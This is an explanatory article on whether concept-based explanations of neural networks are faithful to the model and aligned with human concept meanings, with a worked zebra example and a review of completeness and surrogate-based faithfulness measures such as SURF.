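# Faithfulness and alignment in concept explanations of neural networks

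## What a concept explanation is, and the two ways it can be wrong

A concept explanation explains a neural network's output using concepts that people can name, and gives a figure for how much each concept contributed. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "bedroom" and an explanation that lists "bed" and "pillow". Researchers build such explanations because people can't find concepts such as "bed" by inspecting the network's arithmetic.

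Readers can rely on the list only if it is both faithful and aligned. It is faithful if the concepts and their weights reflect what the network represents and uses, and aligned if each concept means what the reader takes its name to mean. Alignment in this sense is unrelated to the goals of an AI system. An explanation can have either property without the other.

### From pixels to concepts

Explanations of image classifiers used to be mostly saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would change the output. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) illustrates the limits of these maps with a photograph of a red sports car that a classifier has tagged "positive". The map highlights the car, but it doesn't show whether the tag depended on the object being a car, being red or being sporty, or what the classifier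 would do with a red van.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, raised two further problems with saliency maps. Each map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know how much ears matter for "cat" in general has to go through cat pictures one at a time and guess. The user also cannot choose which concept to ask about. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, say that a heat map shows "where" the evidence is, while a concept explanation is supposed to show "what" it is.

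### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives into a new list and passes that list to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which for an image classifier is a score for each possible label. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron, so a layer with 512 neurons turns every photograph into 512 numbers. A list of activations, usually from one chosen layer, is called the model representation, or M.

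Many neurons stand for more than one thing. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (Anthropic, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in a vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for concepts in combinations of neurons. The activations for an input can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A combination, which gives each neuron a weight, is then a direction in that space. A concept direction is one that a researcher takes to stand for a single concept. The further an input's point lies along the direction, the more of the concept the input supposedly contains.

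If labelled examples exist, a researcher can find the direction with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from the network's activations. To find a direction for "stripes", Kim and colleagues run photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept direction is perpendicular to that boundary. About 30 pictures from a search engine were enough for some concepts. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), then computes the share of zebra photographs for which a tiny step along the stripes direction would raise the "zebra" score. Any set of pictures yields some direction, even a meaningless set, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep only concepts for which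 this share differs consistently from one half.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder turns the list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its corresponding direction and adds the results to reconstruct the original activations as closely as possible. According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), having so few active entries pushes each one towards a single meaning. An entry, together with its direction and its activation on each input, is called a latent. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic reported millions of latents from the middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese,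 Greek and several other languages, and on an image of the bridge.

Latents come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and writes a label for it. With a probe, the researcher starts with a name and looks for a direction that matches it. Both methods match a label to a direction using only a sample of inputs, so the label may not fit how the direction behaves on other inputs.

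### Explainers for finished models, and bottleneck models

Probes, TCAV and sparse autoencoders all explain a trained model M without changing it. The explainer computes a set of quantities from M, called the extracted concepts and written Ĥ, and presents them to the user. The network would produce the same output without the explainer, so nothing guarantees that it uses these concepts.

A concept bottleneck model has concepts built into it. The networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which grade osteoarthritis and identify bird species, first predict a set of concepts that people have specified and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. A user can therefore overwrite a single concept and see how that affects the answer. A later design, *FaCT* (2025), splits every output score completely into contributions from the model's own concepts and stays competitive on ImageNet,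 a standard collection of labelled photographs.

Whether people supply the concepts is a separate matter. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, sort the field along both lines, which gives four families:

| | People label the concepts | The method discovers the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer for a finished model | Probes, TCAV | Sparse autoencoders, matrix factorisation |
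| Model that predicts from its concepts | Concept bottleneck models | Part-prototype networks, which match parts of an image to stored examples |

The post-hoc concept bottleneck model is a hybrid. Its builder freezes a trained network, learns a projection from the activations to named concepts, and trains a new classifier on those concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that meaningless random projections can reach competitive accuracy. Enough random mixtures of the activations preserve the information in them, so the new classifier can recover whatever the old one relied on. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that a quantity named "yellow belly" is related to yellow bellies.

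The faithfulness of bottleneck models needs checking, even though much of their appeal is that they seem faithful by design. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be verified. They point to attention weights, the internal weights a language model uses to combine words, which were considered inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on this. Even a bottleneck that works as designed ensures only faithfulness, not alignment. Its final stage does compute from the number labelled "fever", but that number may also carry other information.

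### The two maps

Marconato and colleagues state the distinction using M, Ĥ and a third set of quantities, H, the human concepts that a particular person has and names. Faithfulness is a property of the map between M and Ĥ, and alignment is a property of the map from H to Ĥ. They call the two properties "orthogonal", meaning that neither implies the other.

The map from M to Ĥ is fairly clear, because the explainer is a program that computes it. The map from H to Ĥ is less obvious, because no program connects a person's head to the explainer. They are connected through the input, since the person and the network receive the same photograph. The person notices a colour and a shape in it, and the explainer extracts concepts from the network. If the object turned from blue to red, the person would notice, and the extracted quantity called "red" should increase, but it should not change if the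 object only moved to the left. Marconato and colleagues formalise this, roughly by requiring that each extracted concept depend on one human concept and change monotonically with it.

Suppose a hospital uses a network to mark incoming patients as urgent, and the explanation for one patient is "fever". The explanation is aligned because the probe behind it gives high values for patients with a fever and low values for the others, which matches what doctors mean by the word. But it is unfaithful because fever plays no part in the network's decision, even though it can be read from the activations. The output depends on whether the patient arrived by ambulance.

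Marconato and colleagues describe a case of the opposite failure. A model has learned a concept named "red" that also activates on a few blue objects, and it classifies a blue object as positive because "red" is active. This explanation describes the computation correctly, since that activation did produce the output, but a reader would conclude that the blue object is positive because it is red. The cause here is concept leakage, in which the extracted concept contains information that does not belong to the human concept it is named after.

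H is specific to a particular person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to follow an explanation, but the word is meaningless to the patient. A colour-blind reader does not have the same concept of "red" as the person who labelled the training pictures. Labels usually come from public datasets, and Marconato and colleagues point out that these may attach a familiar name to a meaning that a given expert would reject. Unlike faithfulness, alignment therefore depends on the reader. The same explanation, from the same network and explainer, can be aligned for a radiologist and misaligned for a patient.

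Most uses don't require perfect alignment. People can communicate even when they attach slightly different meanings to the same words. Similarly, an explainer for a classifier of ripe apples needs a well-aligned concept of "red", but its concept of "blue" doesn't matter if "blue" never appears in its explanations. Readers can still misunderstand well-aligned concepts if they are inattentive or if there are too many concepts.

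### Plausible explanations

Readers easily confuse this contrast with an older one. In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg separated faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. One of their examples is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, which produces reasons that sound good but may have played no part in the decision. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation, as when a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models that explain their own answers has put too much weight on plausibility.

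An explanation can help its users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, yet the highlights reflect nothing of how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. That seems right for the map between M and Ĥ, but it cannot be carried over to alignment, because H exists only in people and a test of alignment has to involve them or at least their labels.

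So plausibility is different from alignment. In the hospital example, a correct explanation would list "arrived by ambulance". Every doctor knows what that means, but most would think it a poor medical reason. The explanation is faithful and aligned but implausible, and it is the one the hospital most needs to see. Conversely, the label "red" is convincing beside a picture of a red car, even if the same quantity also activates on blue cars. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) even treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever does the explaining rather than a property of the explanation.

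### Readability, understandability, interpretability

Much of the literature uses other words for the human side, and several of them promise less than alignment.

Li and colleagues define "readability" as the extent to which people can understand an extracted concept. They estimate it automatically from the similarity in meaning between the words that activate the concept most. A latent whose top words are "Internet", "computer" and "networks" scores high. But the measure covers only the strongest activations, and a coherent group of words can still differ from what a reader understands by the label.

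Ramaswamy and colleagues use "understandability" to mean simplicity. Their more understandable explanations use simple functions, a small number of concepts (16 in their main experiments) and yes-or-no values instead of continuous ones. A label such as "bed: yes" is easy to understand but may be false. Their main result is that more understandable explanations are less faithful. For a network with 16 scene categories, the average distance between the explanation's output and the network's rose from 1.26 to 2.95 when yes-or-no labels replaced continuous values. This shows that simplifying the explanation made it less faithful. It does not show that alignment and faithfulness conflict, because the fit between extracted concepts and human labels is a separate term in their method.

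*ConEx* (2026) uses "understandability" in a different sense again. Participants look at an image with one concept highlighted and pick the best match from five candidates. This tests whether people can recognise a concept when they see it again, which they might do by matching textures, even if they have the wrong name for the concept or no name at all.

"Interpretability" has the widest range of meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg use it interchangeably with "explainability", so it includes faithfulness as well. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measures how well latents match concepts that people have annotated. This is close to alignment, but the annotators stand in for the actual reader. Marconato and colleagues use the word to mean that a machine can communicate with a specific person, which requires alignment,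 among other things.

Papers do not all use "faithful" in the same sense. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection faithful when its outputs match the true concept labels on the task's data, so they mainly measure alignment. A good result on their measures does not show that the original network used the concept.

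## Conditions for alignment and for faithfulness, with four worked cases

A network with only two internal quantities can show how an explanation passes or fails on each property. For each photograph, the network stores m1, which is 1 if the picture shows savanna and 0 otherwise, and m2, which is 1 if the picture shows stripes and 0 otherwise. Its score for "zebra" is y = 2·m1, and it tags the picture "zebra" if the score is 2. Stripes have no effect on the score, but the network is often right because most photographs of zebras come from the savanna.

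Suppose that m1 and m2 match what a person would call savanna and stripes in every picture, and that we test the network on 100 pictures. Of these, 45 show both, 45 show neither, 5 show only stripes (a zebra in a stable) and 5 show only savanna (empty grassland).

### Name transfer

Marconato and colleagues define alignment through a thought experiment called name transfer. A person has a display of the quantities that the explainer extracts and a set of knobs, each of which changes one of the person's own concepts in the input. The person turns the "stripes" knob, sees which quantity changes, and names it "stripes". The extracted concepts are aligned if the person can transfer names to them in this way without changing what the names mean.

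Real users have no such knobs, so researchers collect or construct inputs whose concepts they know, run them through the network and look for extracted quantities that match those concepts. In the zebra example, going from a picture of empty savanna to one of savanna with stripes is like turning the "stripes" knob. The 90 pictures in which savanna and stripes are both present or both absent don't help on their own, because going from one kind to the other turns both knobs at once.

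The formal definition requires every extracted concept to have the form

Ĥⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ), with i = π(j).

Here Ĥⱼ is the extracted concept and Hᵢ is the human concept it belongs to. The function π says which human concept that is, μⱼ turns its value into the extracted value, and Nⱼ is independent random noise. Two conditions apply:

- **D1:** as long as Hᵢ stays fixed, Ĥⱼ does not change, even if someone forcibly changes all the other concepts.
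- **D2:** as Hᵢ increases, the average value of Ĥⱼ over the noise either always rises or always falls.

Several extracted concepts may belong to the same human concept, since a person can trace each copy back to it.

D1 includes the word "forcibly" because it concerns what happens when someone changes a concept, so it allows correlations. In the zebra pictures, m2 is a good predictor of savanna, but adding savanna to a picture doesn't change m2, so m2 satisfies D1. The sum m1 + m2 fails because changing either concept changes it. D1 also excludes concept leakage, because if only fever can change the quantity named "fever", that quantity can't contain information about anything else.

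D1 is too weak on its own. Marconato and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to disentanglement, a property that researchers have long linked to interpretability, in which each quantity contains information about at most one underlying factor. But the quantity can depend on that factor in any way. Suppose a hospital's explainer computes "fever" as the distance of the patient's temperature from 37 °C. This satisfies D1 because only temperature affects the number, yet the number is 2 both for a patient at 39 °C and for one at 35 °C, who is dangerously cold. An explainer could even assign a different value to every temperature but in scrambled order. This would preserve all the information, but a person changing the temperature could not predict how the value would change. D2 rules out both of these explainers.

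### What D2 lets through

D2 allows the average to fall as well as rise, so it accepts a reversed scale, such as a quantity that is 0 for savanna and 1 for everything else. This does no harm during name transfer, because the person sees the number drop and can account for it. But someone who receives only the finished explanation would misread "savanna: 0" beside a picture of grassland. Marconato and colleagues note that an application can tighten D2. For an explainer that prints names for its users, D2 should require the value to rise with the concept.

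D2 is easy to satisfy for concepts that are either present or absent. With only two values, any quantity whose average differs between them is monotonic, and the definition puts no limit on the noise. A "stripes" detector that averages 0.51 on pictures with stripes and 0.49 on pictures without them would qualify, even if it were too noisy to be useful for any single picture. The conditions describe the kind of relationship that alignment needs, but its strength has to be measured separately.

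Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, handle reversed scales differently. They study networks that predict from their own concepts, and ask whether these concepts and the final stage together have the "intended semantics". The concepts may be in a different order, and each may be changed in an invertible way, such as by negation, as long as the final stage undoes these changes. If the zebra network stored n = 1 − m1 and computed y = 2 − 2n, it would meet this requirement and every score would stay the same. But a reader who saw n under the name "savanna" would still get it backwards. Bortolotti and colleagues assume that the learned concepts have no names until a user works out which is which, so the user has a chance to notice the reversal.

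### Concepts that come in blocks

The two conditions are sometimes too strict. A person may think of an object's position as left–right and up–down, while the explainer represents it by its distance and angle from the centre of the picture. Moving the object to the left changes both numbers, so D1 fails, even though distance and angle fully describe position. An explainer may also represent colour by three yes-or-no quantities for red, green and blue. If the knob runs from red through green to blue, the green quantity rises and then falls, which violates D2.

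Marconato and colleagues therefore define a block-wise version, in which names transfer between groups of concepts. Each block of extracted concepts may depend on only one block of human concepts, but concepts within a block may mix. Instead of monotonicity, this version requires that the human concepts in the block can be recovered from the average values of the extracted ones. The person must also be able to anticipate how the extracted values will change, which is called simulatability.

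Without the simulatability requirement, people could make any explanation aligned by putting all its concepts into one large block. Marconato and colleagues give "nose shape" and "sky color" as an example of two concepts that don't belong together, since few people could keep track of a mixture of them. Rotating and shifting the coordinates of a position is acceptable, but some other invertible transformations of the coordinates are too complicated to follow. Which ones a person can follow depends on that person's knowledge and mental capacity, and the definition has no formula for this. In their preprint, Marconato and colleagues suggest settling the question with user studies.

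### Matching concepts with mismatched relations

Human concepts often affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and anyone who knows this expects its colour to change with its temperature. Marconato and colleagues use this example to show that a model's concepts can match human concepts individually even when the relations between them do not match.

Suppose an explainer extracts one quantity for temperature and one for colour, and both are aligned. Heating the metal changes its temperature and its colour, so both extracted quantities change. Painting the metal changes only the colour quantity. This is consistent with D1, because heating changes the colour quantity only by changing the metal's actual colour.

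The mismatch appears when the person changes the extracted concepts directly. Inside the machine, the temperature quantity may have no effect on the colour quantity. If so, someone who raises "temperature" from 20 °C to 800 °C would expect "colour" to change from grey to glowing red, but it would stay grey. Marconato and colleagues therefore describe a stronger condition, a form of causal abstraction, for cases where the relations between concepts matter. One can work out the effect of a change by following its consequences among the human concepts and then translating the result, or by translating the change first and then following its consequences inside the machine. The condition holds if both methods always give the same result.

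This matters most for explanations that users can edit. In a concept bottleneck model, a user who overwrites "temperature" may believe that the new output is the model's prediction for hot metal. If the model doesn't also update "colour", the output is its prediction for the new temperature combined with the old colour, which the user didn't intend.

### Invertibility as a basis for faithfulness

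D1 and D2 constrain the map from H to Ĥ but not the map from M to Ĥ. For the second map, Marconato and colleagues suggest invertibility as a starting point. If the map is invertible, anyone who knows the extracted concepts can calculate the activations exactly. Any statement about the extracted concepts then corresponds to a statement about the activations, and any rule that computes the output from the activations can be rewritten to start from the extracted concepts. Marconato and colleagues call this "a solid basis for faithfulness", but add that the rewritten explanation may no longer be simple.

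Most explainers for finished models don't achieve this, because a list of 16 concepts generally can't determine 512 activations. There are exceptions, such as INN, whose architecture guarantees an invertible map, but learning such a map can take an enormous number of labelled examples.

### Four explanations of the zebra network

Explanations often pair each concept's value with its weight. Multiplying the two gives the concept's contribution to the score. The table shows the quantities that four explainers could extract from the zebra network, where k1 = m1 + m2, k2 = m1 − m2, and d = |m1 − m2|.

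| Pictures | Savanna (m1) | Stripes (m2) | Score (y) | k1 | k2 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 with both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 with only stripes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 with only savanna | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**Aligned but unfaithful.** The first explainer reports m2 under the name "stripes" with a weight of 2. The name is correct, since m2 responds to stripes and nothing else. The explanation also agrees with 90 of the 100 decisions. But changing m2 while holding m1 fixed doesn't change the score in any picture. The explanation agrees with the decisions only because savanna and stripes usually occur together. Without the ten exceptions, agreement would rise to 100% and the explanation would be just as wrong. A reader who believed it would expect the network to recognise a zebra in a stable, which it doesn't.

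**Faithful but misaligned.** The second explainer reports k1 and k2, each with a weight of 1. Their sum is (m1 + m2) + (m1 − m2) = 2·m1, which equals the network's score for every picture. The weights also give the correct effect of changes, since raising k1 by some amount while holding k2 fixed raises the score by the same amount. But k1 = 1 can mean stripes without savanna or savanna without stripes.

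The problem arises when someone names k1. If they look at the pictures where k1 is highest, as researchers do with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, they find 45 pictures that all show stripes, so "stripes" seems a good label. For a typical zebra on the savanna, k1 is 2 and k2 is 0, so the explanation attributes the whole score to stripes. For empty grassland, both are 1, so it attributes half the score to stripes, though the picture has none. The reader again comes to believe, falsely, that the network relies on stripes, although this time the arithmetic is exact.

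Calling k1 alone "stripes" would be a mistake even if k1 and k2 were block-wise aligned with the pair savanna and stripes, because the name would belong to the pair. They could be considered aligned in this way because they are the savanna and stripes axes turned by 45 degrees and stretched, a kind of change that Marconato and colleagues accept for positions. But a person would have to be able to think of a background and a texture as one combined concept, as they can with the two coordinates of a position, and that seems unlikely.

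**Faithful and aligned.** The third explainer reports m1 as "savanna" with a weight of 2. This explanation reproduces all 100 scores and correctly predicts that adding savanna to a picture raises the score by 2, while adding stripes leaves it unchanged. The reader correctly learns that the animal does not affect the score, even though this is implausible.

**Unfaithful and misaligned.** The fourth explainer reports d under the name "shape", but d depends on savanna and stripes, not on the animal's outline. Adding stripes raises d from 0 to 1 in a picture without savanna and lowers it from 1 to 0 in a picture with savanna. Half of the 90 pictures with d = 0 have a score of 2, and so do half of the 10 with d = 1, so no rule based on d could predict the scores of these pictures better than a coin toss.

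### Keeping information and describing use

The same network shows the limits of invertibility as a test of faithfulness. The third explainer, which reports only m1, fails the test because m2 can be either 0 or 1 when m1 is 1. Yet the explanation reproduces every score and leaves out only information that the network doesn't use for the score.

Suppose an explainer reports both m1 and m2, with weights of 0 and 2. The map is invertible because the extracted concepts are identical to the activations. But the explanation attributes the score entirely to stripes, which is the same error the first explainer made. Invertibility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct account of what the network uses. It guarantees that a correct account in terms of the extracted concepts exists, here with weights of 2 and 0, but not that the explainer will find it.

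An explanation of a particular decision needs to describe how the network uses a concept, meaning what would happen to the output if that concept changed. This is a different requirement from preserving information, which concerns what someone could reconstruct from the extracted concepts.

A weaker condition on information solves part of the problem. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose "information invariance", which requires a model's intermediate quantities to retain only what is relevant to the output. A rule that starts from these quantities must also give the same outputs as the original model. In the zebra network, m1 by itself meets these requirements, but m2 by itself does not, because on these pictures it contains only about 0.53 of the 1 bit of information in the zebra decision. The pair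 m1 and m2 retains everything relevant, but a rule that gives them weights of 0 and 2 produces the wrong output for the ten exceptional pictures.

On a collection without those ten pictures, the wrong weights would also pass. Barbiero and colleagues themselves say that being able to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. The remaining error shows only when someone changes m2 separately from m1.

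Even an invertible map tested with such changes can mislead if it is allowed to be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher uses an invertible function to convert the activations into new quantities, some of which are supposed to hold a variable of the algorithm. The researcher replaces those quantities with their values from another input, converts everything back into activations and runs the rest of the network. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, this counts as evidence that the network implements it.

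Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible function is allowed, this check can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof needs further assumptions, such as that every layer retains all the information about the input. In their experiments, the match succeeded even for networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Using a flexible invertible function, they matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models, and the outputs changed as predicted 100% of the time. With only linear functions, they came close to a perfect match only with a fully trained model.

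An untrained model can't be using the algorithm, so the success must come from the function the researchers fitted to it. The linear combinations k1 and k2 are too simple to hide much computation, but some invertible explainers aren't. Allowing only linear functions reduces this danger, but they miss concepts that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the function should be.

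### Consistent explanations with swapped meanings

An explanation can also satisfy D1 and D2, be invertible and give every score correctly, but still have the wrong names. Suppose an explainer reports m1 as "stripes" with a weight of 2 and m2 as "savanna" with a weight of 0. Each quantity depends on one human concept and rises with it, but its printed name belongs to the other concept. D1 and D2 ensure that a person could find the right names by turning the knobs, but not that the explainer has printed them. The printed names must also match the concepts that π assigns.

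Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give an example in which such a swap passes a test of consistency. Their test compares the model's conclusion, translated into the user's language, with the conclusion the user draws from the model's translated concepts. The model is interpretable to the user if the two conclusions agree for every input.

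In the example, a model decides whether a pictured digit is even, using concepts with the Latin names *nulla* (zero) and *unum* (one). When shown a zero, the model sets *nulla* to 0 and *unum* to 1, and concludes *par* (even). The translation maps *unum* to "zero", *nulla* to "one" and *par* to "even". The first route translates *par* to "even". The second tells the user that the digit is a zero, and the user also concludes "even". The routes agree because the translation reverses the model's mistake. But a reader who knows Latin will read the model's own explanation as "even, because it is a one".

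Barbiero and colleagues fix this by using a probe to find which human concept each of the model's concepts matches, then swapping the Latin labels. This requires pictures in which the two concepts have different values. In the zebra example, m1 and m2 have the same value in 90 of the pictures, so only the other ten could show that their names are swapped.

Training can produce such swaps whenever two concepts have the same effect on the answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model with a fixed rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The model learns both concepts from examples that show only whether the car should stop. Confusing pedestrians with red lights doesn't reduce its accuracy, because either one means the car should stop. It may also learn a "red light" concept that responds to both, in which case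 exchanging the labels would not help. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation then includes a red light that isn't there.

The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. In their example, the new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. A model that represents a pedestrian only as a "red light" would detect no pedestrians, and the car would drive on.

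## Testing faithfulness by rebuilding the model's output from the concepts

If an explanation captures how a network uses its concepts, someone who has only the explanation should be able to work out the network's output. To test this, the explainer extracts concepts from an input, a rule called a surrogate computes an output from the explanation alone, and the tester compares it with the network's output. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) calls an explanation completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the network's output for every input. In practice, testers average the error over a set of test inputs.

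For the zebra network, the obvious surrogate multiplies each extracted concept by its stated weight and adds up the results. The explainer that reports only "stripes" gets 10 of the 100 scores wrong by 2 each, so its average error is 0.2. The one that reports only "savanna" has no error. The one that reports k1 and k2 also has no error, even though its readers would misunderstand it, because the test checks only the map between M and Ĥ, not what the names mean to people.

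### How much work the surrogate does

The surrogates used in these tests vary widely in complexity. One comes from ICE, which Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ICE finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. One lists a few concept directions, and the other gives the amount of each concept at every position in every image. The surrogate multiplies the two tables to get approximate activations and passes them to the remaining layers of the original network.

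*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) presents ConceptSHAP. Its surrogate contains a small neural network with 500 hidden units, which is trained to turn concept values back into activations. The original network's remaining layers then compute the output from these activations.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it should reflect the calculation a reader would do to get from the explanation to the output. Readers can't run a trained network or the original model's final layers in their heads. Suppose an explainer for the zebra network reports only c = m1 + 2·m2, under the name "wildlife". This is 0 for pictures with neither savanna nor stripes, 1 for savanna only, 2 for stripes only and 3 for both. The network's score is 2 when c is odd and 0 when it is even. A small trained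 network could learn this pattern and reproduce all 100 scores, which would make the explanation look perfectly faithful. But a reader who sees "wildlife: 3" has no way to know that odd numbers mean "zebra". A surrogate that only multiplies c by a weight can't reproduce the scores, since the score is 2 at c = 1 and 0 at c = 2.

A surrogate should also use the importance the explanation gives each concept, which the surrogates from ICE and ConceptSHAP don't do. For the explainer that reports m1 and m2 with the wrong weights of 0 and 2, a surrogate that only rebuilds the activations has no error, while the weighted sum has an average error of 0.2.

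The last choice is which outputs to compare. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the surrogate and the network chose the same label, and the relative error in the surrogate's score for the correct class. When comparing labels, they considered only five candidate classes, although one of their networks had 1,000. A surrogate can do well on both measures and still get the scores of most other classes wrong, which matters to a reader who wants to know why the network chose "zebra" rather than "horse".

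### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues introduced their surrogate to measure completeness, the extent to which a set of concepts is sufficient to recover the model's predictions. Their score is

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy the surrogate can reach from the concepts, A_model is the network's accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network is right 95% of the time, the surrogate 48% and a random guesser 1%, the completeness is 47/94, or 0.5.

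They use an example to show why concepts need testing as a set. A model receives several independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time, and outputs 1 if an odd number are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so that set has a completeness of 0. Adding the last concept raises completeness to 1. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for completeness among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each concept adds to the score across all sets of the others.

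The formula scores the surrogate and the network against the correct labels but doesn't compare their predictions with each other. If each is right on 90 of 100 images but they get different images wrong, the completeness is 1, even though they disagree on 20 images. Yeh and colleagues also point out that a set of concepts can be complete without making sense to people, and suggest that the network may then be relying on concepts that are hard to explain.

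Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) define completeness without a trained surrogate in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*. In MCD, a concept can consist of several directions instead of one. The method uses the last hidden layer of an image classifier, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. MCD splits the activations into one part for each concept and a leftover part that no concept covers. Applying the class's weights to each part gives its contribution, and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score.

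The sum is exact only because it includes the leftover part. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the class's weight vector **w** the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |**w**⊥|² / |**w**|²,

where **w**⊥ is the portion of **w** outside the concepts. In their experiments they added concepts until η reached 0.5, so half of the squared length of **w** remained in the leftover part. In their example of a police van, this part mainly covered the background and was the only one that lowered the van's score. A reader who saw only the named concepts would miss it.

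A high η doesn't require meaningful concepts either, since enough random directions cover the whole space and give η = 1.

### The SURF measure

Kumar and Ahuja designed a measure called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness) to avoid these problems. Its surrogate computes the score of class i as

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁cᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂cᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖcᵢₖ + bᵢ,

where the c's are the values of the k concepts that explain class i, the α's are their stated importances, and bᵢ is the constant from the network's own final layer. The surrogate has nothing to learn and does not rebuild the activations. It suits the final layer because the network itself computes its scores there as a weighted sum. Any error must therefore come from the concepts or their importances, and not from forcing a complicated calculation into a simple form.

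SURF measures the error in two ways. The first is the average absolute difference between the network's scores and the surrogate's, over all images and all classes. The second compares probabilities. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the error for one image is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ (|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + …).

This error ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both choose the first class, so they agree perfectly if we compare only their top classes. But the probabilities differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the error is half their sum, or 0.3. The surrogate has shifted 30% of the probability to the third class, making it a close second, when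 the network gives it the lowest probability.

Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because each can miss something. Softmax shrinks differences among unlikely classes, so a surrogate can get the probabilities nearly right while getting many scores wrong. The average score error weights every class equally, including the predicted one. For the VGG11 network, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest score error of the methods they tested, 0.47, but its probability error was 0.567.

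### Testing the measures with random explanations

Nobody has a list of explanations with known degrees of faithfulness to check a measure against, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three whose order of faithfulness they knew. They used a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which they had trained further to sort photographs into 101 categories.

The "perfect" explanation consists of the classifier's final weights. Each class has one concept, whose direction is that class's weight vector and whose importance is the vector's length. The second explanation keeps these directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third uses random directions as well as random importances. A sound measure should give zero error for the first explanation, a higher error for the second, and the highest for the third. The table gives averages over ten runs.

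| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF: same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF: probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE: same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ICE: probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP: same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ConceptSHAP: probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

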